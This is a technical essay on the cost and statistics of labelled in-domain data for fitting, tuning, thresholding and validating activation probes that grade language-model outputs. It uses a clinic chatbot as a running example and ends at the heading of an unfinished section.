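# The cost of labelled in-domain data for probe-based evaluation of language models

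## What a probe is and where its labels come from

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and predicts something about the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true or a request is dangerous. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in the mid-2010s to study what the layers of a neural network encode. Researchers now also use probes as graders and monitors. Human experts are slow and expensive, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades text by writing out a verdict) requires another model run for every item. A probe adds almost no computation to a single pass of a model over the text, and if that model is already writing the answer, no extra pass is needed.

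A probe's output means nothing until developers fit the probe to labelled examples, which are texts already marked with the right answer. Probes often fail on material unlike those examples, so developers need in-domain labels, meaning labels for the same kinds of prompt and output, from the same source, as the probe will be used on. The cost of these labels largely determines where a probe can replace human and model judges.

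### From a chatbot's reply to a score

A clinic might want to know what share of its chatbot's replies to patients are medically correct. Its physicians would read a sample of replies and label each one 1 if it contains a medical error and 0 if it does not. The clinic would then pick a reader model, a language model whose internal activity it can record, and feed it each patient's question and the chatbot's reply. The reader model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called activations. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses probes to detect claims that the supplied documents do not support. Its vectors have 2,048 numbers in the smallest reader model and 5,120 in the largest.

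A reply of 200 tokens leaves 200 vectors at every layer, and the clinic needs one. It fixes a layer, often near the middle of the stack. Then it either takes the vector of the last token, which can carry information about everything before it, or averages the vectors over the whole reply. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used the last token; Rathmayr and colleagues averaged. Call the resulting vector h. Logistic regression turns it into a probability that the reply contains an error:

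p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. Training means finding the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + α‖w‖²

over the N labelled replies, where yᵢ is the physicians' label. The sum grows when the probe assigns a low probability to the right label. The last term, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) includes in the same form, penalises large weights. It matters because a vector with thousands of entries gives the probe thousands of ways to fit a few hundred labels by accident. Rathmayr and colleagues ran into this even with 15,090 labelled responses: their probe separated the training responses almost perfectly and did much worse on new ones, until they either tuned the penalty or compressed each vector to 512 numbers. The reader model itself stays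 unchanged throughout.

The mean-difference probe is simpler still. It averages the vectors of the erroneous replies, averages those of the correct replies, and subtracts:

θ = mean(h, erroneous) − mean(h, correct)

The probe gives each reply a score, θ·h, and classifies the reply by comparing that score with a cut-off. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the mean-difference direction θ depends only on the two class averages, while logistic regression adjusts its weights to every training example. This extra flexibility can improve accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained both probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, logistic regression correctly classified 82.3% of held-out answers from the same set, compared with 77.1% for the mean-difference probe.

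Some probes take their input from contrast pairs, two prompts that differ only in the answer they assert. The clinic would run each reply through the reader model twice, once followed by "This reply is medically incorrect" and once by "This reply is medically correct", and record the vector at the final word each time. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, subtract from each vector the average for its ending, which removes the effect of the ending itself, and then take the difference within each pair:

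d = (h⁺ − μ⁺) − (h⁻ − μ⁻)

The subtraction should largely remove whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic and style of the reply. Logistic regression then uses the difference d instead of h. A probe can also use d without labels, by replacing the fitted weights with the direction along which d varies most. This works only if correctness is the largest source of variation left after the subtraction.

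### Measures of performance

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect reply scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less informative for anyone who has to act on a score.

The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to how probes are used in practice. The user sets the threshold so that the probe wrongly flags a chosen share of correct replies, say 10%, then measures the share of erroneous replies it catches. The two measures can differ widely. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. On Llama-3.3-70B, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.867 and caught 64.5% of the fabrications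 at a 10% false-positive rate.

F1 applies to a probe with its threshold already fixed. It combines precision (the share of flagged replies that really are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong replies that the probe flags, another name for the true-positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on how common errors are, because precision falls when they are rare. At a threshold of 0.5, Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on a test set in which 34.9% of responses contained unsupported claims. On GPT-4's responses, where the rate was 9.3%, F1 was about 0.40, although the AUROC was still 0.811.

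Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, whether those are people or a person and a probe:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha can be calculated with missing ratings and any number of raters, and on a five-point scale it can give a four-point disagreement more weight than a one-point disagreement. Agreement can be low even among experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians rated German clinical questions as easy, medium or hard, and alpha was 0.208.

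### The four jobs of labels

Researchers use labels to fit a probe's weights, choose its layer and settings, set its threshold and test the finished probe. The number of labels each step needs is a statistical question. The right source for them is easier to see, because each step fails in its own way when the examples come from outside the domain where the probe will be used.

A probe fitted by logistic regression uses whatever separates the two groups of examples. If the erroneous replies in the training set happen to be shorter, the probe may partly learn to detect short replies. Rathmayr and colleagues compared training on their 15,090 human-labelled responses, which had the same format as the test material, with training on general question-answering sets 6.6 to 28 times as large, whose labels came from word overlap with a reference answer. Probes trained on the smaller, matched set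 scored 0.080 to 0.208 AUROC higher in the fairer of their two comparisons. The probes also differed in layer and numerical precision, so the mismatch in data may not explain the whole gap.

Developers choose a probe's layer and settings by training many candidates and keeping the one that does best on labelled examples outside the training set. Liu and colleagues trained 1,024 preliminary probes, one for each attention head (a subunit of a layer), and ranked them on validation sets of 100 examples each. Rathmayr and colleagues found that reading the final layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078, and that averaging over the response beat any single token by at least 0.070. Yet Obeso and colleagues read a layer 95% of the way through the model's layers and scored each token separately, because they wanted to locate errors inside long answers. The clinic can't safely copy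 any setting without trying it on its own replies.

*Setting the threshold.* *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that a Google DeepMind team built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on a labelled validation set, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. A threshold from another source reflects that source's error rate, so Rathmayr and colleagues tell users with a different rate to set their own threshold.

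*Checking the result.* The final test needs replies that were not used in the other three jobs, because the best score among many candidates is partly due to luck. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that picking the best of 84 combinations on their test data inflated F1 by only 0.007, but they had 2,700 test responses. Luck would affect the result far more for a clinic with 100.

The clinic's own question shows why the check has to be local. Suppose that 10% of its replies contain an error, and that the probe catches 70% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones. It then flags 7% + 9% = 16% of all replies, well above the true share. The clinic can undo the distortion:

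true error share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

which gives (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10. But it must know both rates for its own chatbot and patients, and only labelled replies from that source can supply them.

### Whose text and whose activations

In the clinic example, the reader model did not write the replies. Rathmayr and colleagues also separate the reader from the writer, and they applied a single probe to text from six models. Leaving one of the six out of training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02, though all six date from 2023. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise uses the activations of small reader models to grade text. The reader can also be an LLM judge. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a judge's activations to predict whether its verdict was right.

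Other probes read a model's activations as it writes its own answer. Those trained by Obeso and colleagues can flag a fabricated name before the model finishes the sentence, without using another model. To train them, the researchers had two main models answer 8,000 long-form prompts each and three other models answer 2,000 each, then had each model's answers labelled separately. A new model writes new answers and may make new kinds of error, so a clinic that replaces its chatbot may need new labels.

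A probe for a new chatbot may not need new labels for training. A label belongs to a text, and any model can process that text again, so changing only the model that reads it takes computing time but no new labels. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own, with a difference within 0.02 AUROC. But the old labels cannot show how often the new chatbot is wrong.

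Both arrangements require access to activations. A company can probe its own models, and anyone can probe a model with published weights, but a user can't probe a model through a commercial interface that returns only text. A clinic that uses a closed chatbot therefore has to probe a separate, open reader model.

### What labels cost and how they go wrong

Published prices per label vary by a factor of about 1,000. The prices below come from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech; *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026); *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), on what "they" refers to in a sentence; and *CrowdAgent* (2025), on a labelling system, which uses a platform's rates as its prices for human labels.

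| Who labels | Price per example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, hate speech | $0.08 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Three crowd workers per example, sentiment | £0.41 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Crowd workers, pronouns | $0.41 paid, $0.93 per usable example | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| Local students, pronouns | $0.69 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
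| Person, simple item | $0.015 | *CrowdAgent* |
| Person with specialist knowledge | $1.50 | *CrowdAgent* |
| GPT-5.2, hate speech | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Self-hosted language model, sentiment | up to $0.0025 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, sentiment | about $0.36 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |

Unlike the clinic's tasks, most of these involve short texts and require no training. At an assumed $100 an hour, a physician who needs five minutes per reply costs about $8 a label.

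Experts can still disagree about labels. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians judge whether answers were correct, and the average pairwise Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect) was 0.612. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians independently judged whether chatbot replies met specific medical criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, a kappa of 0.51. One physician's labels therefore reflect a good deal of that physician's own judgement, and using a panel multiplies the labelling cost.

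Crowd workers can be careless as well as disagree with each other. The price of labelling in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* more than doubled because the researchers had to pay unreliable workers and then discard their answers. For a question about drug interactions, even careful workers would need specialist knowledge.

Answer keys, such as the solutions to exam questions, cost almost nothing to reuse. But they seldom include realistic wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues took theirs from multiple-choice options or had GPT models write convincing false ones. A key can also be wrong for the country where it is used. When Hisada and colleagues compared machine-translated grading criteria with versions that physicians had adapted to Japanese medicine, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% from simply grading again.

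LLM judges are the obvious substitute for physicians, but the evidence on them is mixed. The best judge in Philipp and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for the physicians. But four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated judges did, and seven of nine almost never declined to judge. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.37% of 3,864 items, all from one model's answers. *ProMedical* (2026) traces 17% of GPT-4.1's grading errors to specialised medical definitions. These errors are hard to fix with a better prompt unless someone knows the definition. Even with web search, the labels that Obeso and colleagues obtained from Claude matched a human's in only 84% of 50 cases.

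To make synthetic data, researchers ask a language model to write some correct replies and some with an error, then label each reply according to what they requested. They pay only for generating the text. However, the model may not make the requested error, and errors made on request may not resemble those a chatbot makes unprompted.

A probe trained on a judge's labels or on synthetic data can learn these faults, and a test set from the same source will not reveal them. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews the medical evidence, keeps physicians as the reference and calls for a judge to pass a separate comparison with them on each criterion. The clinic can spend less on the labels used to train its probe, but its physicians still have to grade some of the chatbot's actual replies.

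## What statistics says about how many labels are needed

A hundred labelled replies may be enough to fit a probe but far too few to set its threshold or measure how often a chatbot is wrong. Each task needs its own calculation, and most of these are simple enough for a clinic to do before paying for any labels. The examples below use invented numbers and simplified models to show how the number of labels needed grows. A real probe may need more or fewer.

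### Fitting the weights

Suppose that the activations of erroneous replies scatter around a point m, and those of correct replies around −m. Both form Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with a variance of 1 in each of d dimensions. The length |m| measures how well the activations separate the two classes. A developer labels n replies, half from each class, and fits the mean-difference probe. Halving the difference between the class averages leaves the probe's verdicts unchanged and gives

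θ = m + e

where e is sampling error. Each class average rests on n/2 replies, so its variance is 2/n in each dimension, and half the difference between two such averages has a variance of 1/n. Over d dimensions, the squared length of e comes to about d/n.

A new erroneous reply has activations m + z, where z is its own random scatter, and its score is θ·m + θ·z. The term θ·m is close to |m|², because e is as likely to point along m as against it. The term θ·z averages zero, with a standard deviation of |θ|, or about √(|m|² + d/n). With the cut-off at zero, the probe is right whenever the sum is positive, so

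accuracy ≈ Φ( |m|² / √(|m|² + d/n) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. By symmetry, the same formula holds for correct replies. For |m| = 2, a probe with unlimited labels would reach Φ(2), or 97.7%. With fewer labels the formula gives:

| Numbers per vector (d) | Training labels (n) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 91% |
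| 5,000 | 10,000 | 97% |
| 50 | 100 | 97% |

Accuracy depends on d and n only through the ratio d/n, so a vector with 100 times as many dimensions needs 100 times as many labels for the same accuracy. Early labels improve accuracy the most. With 5,000 dimensions, the probe makes half of its eventual gain over guessing by about 140 labels, but needs about 2,600 to reach 95% accuracy. When d/n is much larger than |m|², accuracy depends on |m|²√(n/d), so halving the signal strength |m| multiplies the labels needed by 16.

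Labels are less informative on average when the model rarely errs or the labeller is careless. With n₁ erroneous and n₀ correct replies, the formula still holds if 4n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) replaces n. A random sample of 100 replies from a chatbot that errs 10% of the time contains about 10 errors, and is equivalent to only 36 labels split evenly between the classes. With 5,000 dimensions, this lowers accuracy from 71% to 63%. If the labeller gets 10% of labels wrong at random in an evenly split sample, the gap between the two class averages shrinks by a fifth, and n labels are equivalent to about 0.64n correct ones. Consistent mistakes are worse, because they point the probe in the wrong direction and more labels of the same kind don't correct it.

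Real activations violate several of these assumptions. Their variance differs greatly from one direction to another, and the directions are correlated. For the mean-difference probe, the sum of the squared variances along independent directions then replaces d. A few very noisy directions can dominate that sum, while thousands of nearly constant ones add almost nothing. Logistic regression can learn to give noisy directions less weight, which the formula doesn't cover. Compressing the vectors first, as Rathmayr and colleagues did, reduces d without using any labels, but it helps only if the compressed vector keeps the direction that separates the classes.

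The classes may also not be linearly separable. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks at predicting, before a model answers, whether it will succeed. Under ordinary decoding, the networks were little or no better at predicting success or failure. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, reasoned at length before answering, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and the network 0.76. Extra labels can't overcome that kind of limit on a linear probe. Switching to a network doesn't reliably help, though. When predicting a continuous success rate under heavy reasoning, the networks lost more accuracy than the linear probes did.

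### Labels from the wrong domain

Now suppose that the developer has unlimited labels, but from another source. In use, the class centres lie at ±m′, as far apart as in training but along a direction at an angle t to m. The sampling error e has vanished, so θ = m, and accuracy in use is

Φ( m·m′ / |m| ) = Φ( |m| cos t )

For |m| = 2, that is 84% at 60 degrees and 50%, the same as guessing, at 90 degrees. No quantity of labels from the old source improves on these figures. To find how many labels from the new source would do as well, set this formula equal to the one for n in-domain labels, which gives

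n = d / (|m|² tan² t)

With 5,000 dimensions, about 420 in-domain labels are as useful as an unlimited number from a source 60 degrees away. At 30 degrees, it takes 3,750 in-domain labels to match the source, so a clinic with a few hundred labels of its own might do better with a large set from a similar source.

Anything that correlates with the label can produce such an angle. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that the length of a model's reasoning, the form of its answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict whether the final answer is right. Suppose again that errors in the training data come in shorter replies, and that correctness and length contribute equally to |m| = 2. The probe is 97.7% accurate on that data. If length is unrelated to errors at the clinic, accuracy there falls to 84%, although a probe that used only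 the correctness direction would reach 92%. If the clinic's errors come in longer replies, the two contributions cancel and accuracy falls to chance. Such correlations may partly explain the losses that Rathmayr and colleagues saw with general training sets.

The angle is unknown in practice. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for any two domains. They call the domain that supplies the training labels the source and the domain of use the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a chosen family satisfies

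target error ≤ source error + ½D + 4√[ (2v ln(2u) + ln(2/δ)) / u ] + λ

*Source error* is the share of source examples that the classifier gets wrong. Held-out labels from the source are enough to measure it.

*D* is the divergence between the domains. Any two probes in the family disagree on some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts, and *D* is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. It depends only on the texts, so no labels are needed. In practice, developers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The better the classifier does, the further apart the domains are. Ben-David and colleagues used this method, though they note that it gives a lower bound on the divergence, while the theorem requires an upper bound.

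*The square-root term* allows for error in estimating D from u unlabelled texts per domain. Here v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family is and equals d + 1 for linear probes with an offset. With 5,000 dimensions, a million texts from each domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 1.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the inequality gives no guarantee in this case. The inequality is still useful for separating the reasons why transfer fails.

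*λ* is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single probe in the family can achieve. If it is large, no probe in the family does well on both domains.

Estimating λ requires target labels, because one of its two terms is an error rate on the target. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would have no need to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible in their experiments on Amazon product reviews, which was reasonable because praise for a book and praise for a frying pan share many words. The assumption is less safe for medical correctness. Suppose that two countries' guidelines give opposite verdicts on 10% of a chatbot's replies. The replies are the same in both countries, so D is zero and the unlabelled text gives no sign of the disagreement. But any probe must be wrong about each disputed reply in one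 country or the other, so λ is at least 0.10.

Developers can try to shrink D by transforming the activations until the two domains look alike. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that this can fall short when no classifier has a low error on both domains. The transformation may even raise the lowest achievable joint error. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case from image recognition in which researchers trained a network to hide which domain an image came from. This error was much higher on that network's features than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

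A developer who has some target labels can train on both source and target labels and choose how much weight each set receives. Ben-David and colleagues derived the weighting that minimises their bound. In their example, with a VC dimension of 1,601 and a total divergence (½D plus its estimation error and λ) of 0.715, source labels stop being useful at about 3,130 target labels (1,601/0.715²). Beyond that, adding even unlimited source data makes the bound worse. With apparel reviews as the target, the weighting that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave low test error. The figure of 3,130 is less transferable because the bound has to cover the worst possible pair of domains. In the Gaussian example above, in-domain labels overtook a distant source much sooner.

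### Comparing candidate probes

When developers compare two candidate probes on the same labelled examples, only the examples that exactly one of the two gets right can tell them apart. If b is the number that only the first gets right and c the number that only the second does, McNemar's test computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

In McNemar's test, which compares two probes on the same replies, equally good probes would produce a statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Suppose one probe is 85% accurate, the other is 82% accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of replies. Detecting the difference with 80% probability then takes about 1,300 labelled test replies. A clinic with 200 labelled replies can rule out a bad layer but can't rank several good ones.

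*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of power analysis into a procedure for planning a probing dataset. The researcher runs a small pilot study with two probing set-ups and records the gap between their scores. The researcher then puts half that gap into a theoretical bound on how far a fitted classifier can fall short of the best in its family, and solves for n, the recommended number of training examples. With training, validation and test data in the ratio 4:1:1, the full dataset is one and a half times the size of the training set. If the pilot gap is tiny, say half a percentage point, the two set-ups may be equivalent, in which case more data won't separate them. To find out, Zhu and colleagues suggest repeating the pilot or rotating the data through six folds.

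They checked the recommendations by repeatedly sampling large existing datasets and counting how often McNemar's test found a difference. They took 80% as sufficient power.

| Comparison | Pilot gap in accuracy | Training examples recommended | Training examples that gave enough power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT against a damaged copy, detecting swapped words | 9 to 15 points | 17,331 to 49,647 | 1,024 |
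| BERT against GloVe, detecting verb tense | 1 to 5 points | 158,315 to 4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Logistic regression against a small neural network, detecting swapped words | 1 to 2 points | 801,472 to 7,757,460 | more than 65,000, if any |

BERT is an early language model and GloVe is an older set of word vectors. When there was a difference to find, the recommended sample sizes were always large enough, but often many times larger than necessary. They also varied by up to 29-fold for the same comparison, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, which the pilot measures poorly.

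The theoretical half of the procedure also miscounts the probe's possible settings. A probe with D weights and an offset, each of which can take 2³² values, has (2³²)^(D+1) possible settings. Zhu and colleagues use 2³² × (D + 1), which is far smaller. With the correct count, a 13-point gap would require about 8 million training examples instead of about 22,000. The resampling check doesn't depend on the bound and is the part worth copying.

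### Setting a threshold

A clinic may want 95% confidence that its probe wrongly flags no more than 1% of correct replies. If the probe wrongly flagged exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n correct replies would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The clinic therefore needs about 300 labelled correct replies with no false alarms. If one false alarm occurs, it needs about 470 in total. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 with no false alarms.

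Looser guarantees need fewer labels. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) sets probe cut-offs by conformal prediction, a method that uses the ranking of scores on a labelled validation set. A simple version for the clinic would put the cut-off at the highest score among 99 correct replies. A new correct reply is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of exceeding the cut-off. But that 1% is an average over all the samples the clinic might have drawn. For any one sample, the chance that the true rate is above 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%.

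Both calculations assume independent replies from the domain of use, but replies to the same patient tend to be similar. If the 300 negatives came from 60 patients with five replies each, and false alarms within a patient had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 100 independent replies. A change of domain can cause larger errors. In the Gaussian example with |m| = 2, if a new style of reply moves all activations one standard deviation towards the erroneous side, the false-positive rate rises from 2.3% to 16%. AUROC stays the same because every score moves by the same amount.

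Misses are harder to count than false alarms when errors are rare. If 0.5% of replies contain a dangerous error, finding 100 such replies requires labelling about 20,000 chosen at random. At the $8 per physician label assumed earlier, that costs $160,000. Even then, a measured sensitivity (true-positive rate) of 80% would have a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

If the clinic labelled only the replies that the probe flags, it would need fewer labels to find errors, but it couldn't estimate the probe's sensitivity. With 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, 29% of flagged replies would contain a real error, so about 350 labels would yield 100 errors. To estimate sensitivity, the clinic would also need to find some of the errors that the probe missed, which occur in about one in 1,000 unflagged replies.

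### Correcting an estimated rate

To estimate what share of replies contain an error, the clinic earlier corrected a flagged share of 16% to a true share of 10%. Its formula was the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. With p for the flagged share, and specificity (the share of correct replies that the probe leaves unflagged) in place of the false-positive rate, the formula becomes

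true rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to LLM judges, adds confidence intervals, and gives a way to allocate the calibration labels that narrows those intervals. The formula works the same way for a probe.

The corrected estimate of the error rate is very sensitive to specificity when errors are rare. Suppose a probe flags 7% of replies and has a sensitivity of 80%. If its specificity is 95%, the estimated rate is 0.02/0.75, or 2.7%. If its specificity is 94%, the estimate is 0.01/0.74, or 1.4%. A one-point drop in specificity therefore halves the estimate, and measuring specificity to within one point takes about 1,800 labelled negatives. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the confidence interval can also widen sharply when sensitivity and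 specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula divides by their sum minus 1, which is then small and uncertain.

Published attempts with LLM judges run into these limits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating* (2026) tests a judge that decides whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. On the MovieLens film catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring a deployed transaction agent flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When p is zero, the estimate can't be above zero, whatever the sensitivity. The paper proposes a dedicated round of about 200 human labels, each covering a single conversational turn, as the judge's scores do.

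A better-supported example comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments are similar. Human labels on 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, and the researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, so the researchers redrew both error rates at random 10,000 times to include this uncertainty in their intervals. They also resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from one paper aren't independent. They still assume that GPT-5.4's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs, which resampling can't test.

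### Combining a few labels with many scores

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct approach. They estimate how far a predictor's average is off and subtract that amount, with no need for its sensitivity or specificity. Let f be the probe's output for a reply, either a 0-or-1 flag or a probability, and y the physician's label. With N unlabelled and n labelled replies,

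estimate = average of f over the N unlabelled − average of (f − y) over the n labelled

The average of f over the unlabelled replies contains the true rate plus the probe's bias. The average of (f − y) is an estimate of that bias, so subtracting it leaves the true rate, however poor the probe is. The two averages come from separate replies, so their variances add:

variance = Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N

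The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. If the probe is accurate, f − y is almost always zero and the interval is narrow.

The clinic's probe isn't that accurate. Suppose it flags 16% of 10,000 unlabelled replies. Among 200 replies that physicians have labelled, 20 contain errors. The probe catches 14 of these and also flags 18 correct replies, so it flags 32 in total, which is 12 too many, or 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 16% gives an estimated error rate of 10%, with a margin of error of 4.8 points. The 200 labels alone also give 10%, but with a margin of only 4.2 points. Using the probe makes the estimate less precise here because the probe's errors vary more than the labels do.

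Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight c that controls how much the probe counts:

estimate = average of y (labelled) + c × [ average of f (unlabelled) − average of f (labelled) ]

Setting c = 0 ignores the probe, and c = 1 gives the original method. When N is much larger than n, the variance is

[ Var(y) − 2c Cov(y, f) + c² Var(f) ] / n

This variance is smallest at c = Cov(y, f)/Var(f), where it equals Var(y)(1 − ρ²)/n, with ρ the correlation between the probe's output and the label. Labels alone give a variance of Var(y)/n, so the probe cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). That factor is 2.8 for a correlation of 0.8 but only 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5. These figures assume many more unlabelled replies than labelled ones. With equal numbers of each, a correlation of 0.8 cuts the labels needed by a factor of only 1.5. In simulations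 with 10,000 unlabelled points, the weighted method was essentially never worse than either ignoring the predictions or trusting them fully.

For the clinic, the correlation is 0.49 and the best weight about 0.4. Its options with the same 200 labels compare as follows:

| Method | Margin of error around 10% |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, c = 1 | ±4.8 points |
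| Prediction-powered, best c | ±3.6 points |

Rogan-Gladen's poor performance isn't specific to these numbers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples its variance is always higher than that of prediction-powered inference, even when the latter is unweighted. They also showed that for yes-or-no verdicts the weighted version is as efficient as any estimator can be without further assumptions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one practical advantage of Rogan-Gladen. Its calibration labels can be reused for several evaluated models if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them, whereas the weighted method needs labels from the particular model under evaluation. A clinic that changes chatbots could reuse its old estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity only if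 the new chatbot's errors are as easy to spot as the old one's.

High correlations are hard to reach when errors are rare. The probe with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would have an AUROC of about 0.99 in the Gaussian model, which most developers would call excellent. At an error rate of 0.5%, however, most of its flags are false alarms, so their correlation with the labels is only 0.48 and the saving is again 1.3-fold. Using the probability instead of the flag may help, since it distinguishes a narrow pass from a clear one.

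Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed a more general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. When a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, debiasing methods of this kind can at best halve the number of labels needed. The reductions they measured in practice were smaller. A probe with 90% sensitivity and specificity, applied to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, would reduce the labels needed about 1.6-fold. A probe much more accurate than the chatbot could reduce them further. Such accuracy is more plausible when the probe learns from physicians' labels than when it relies on what a similar model has already learned.

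Prediction-powered inference in its basic form assumes that the labelled and unlabelled replies are random draws from the same source, which rules out labelled replies that staff picked because they looked suspicious. It also assumes that the probe was not trained on the labelled replies, since a probe looks more accurate on its own training data and the correction would be too small. A clinic with 200 labels would therefore have to use some for training and keep the rest for the correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this split by training several predictors, each on a different part of the labels, and correcting each one with the labels left out of its training. This gave consistently more statistical power than setting some labels aside for training, and its confidence intervals varied less in width.

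## Experiments that train in one domain and test in another

The formulas above depend on how far apart two domains are, and a clinic can't know that distance in advance. Researchers measure the effect of that distance directly by fitting a probe on labelled examples from dataset A, then testing it on held-out examples from A and on examples from dataset B. If the probe does well on A and badly on B, labels from A may be a poor substitute for labels from B.

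The drop from A to B isn't quite the cost of the missing labels, though, because B may simply be harder. A better measure keeps the test set fixed:

cost of lacking labels from B = (score on B after training on B) − (score on B after training on A)

Even when a probe is trained and tested on the same dataset, its score varies a great deal from one dataset to another. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) on 17 datasets. Their main experiments split each dataset into training, validation and test parts, so they don't measure transfer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a supervised probe called SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93 on calls to software tools, 0.81 on average for question answering and 0.67 on news summaries. If a probe trained on tool calls scored 0.67 on summaries, its AUROC would be 0.26 lower than on tool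 calls, but no lower than if it had been trained on labelled summaries.

A probe trained on in-domain labels can perform worse than a method that needs no training. On multilingual questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the SAPLMA probe scored 0.68, while perplexity, which is higher when the probability the model assigned to its own answer is lower, scored 0.79.

### Early evidence of weak transfer

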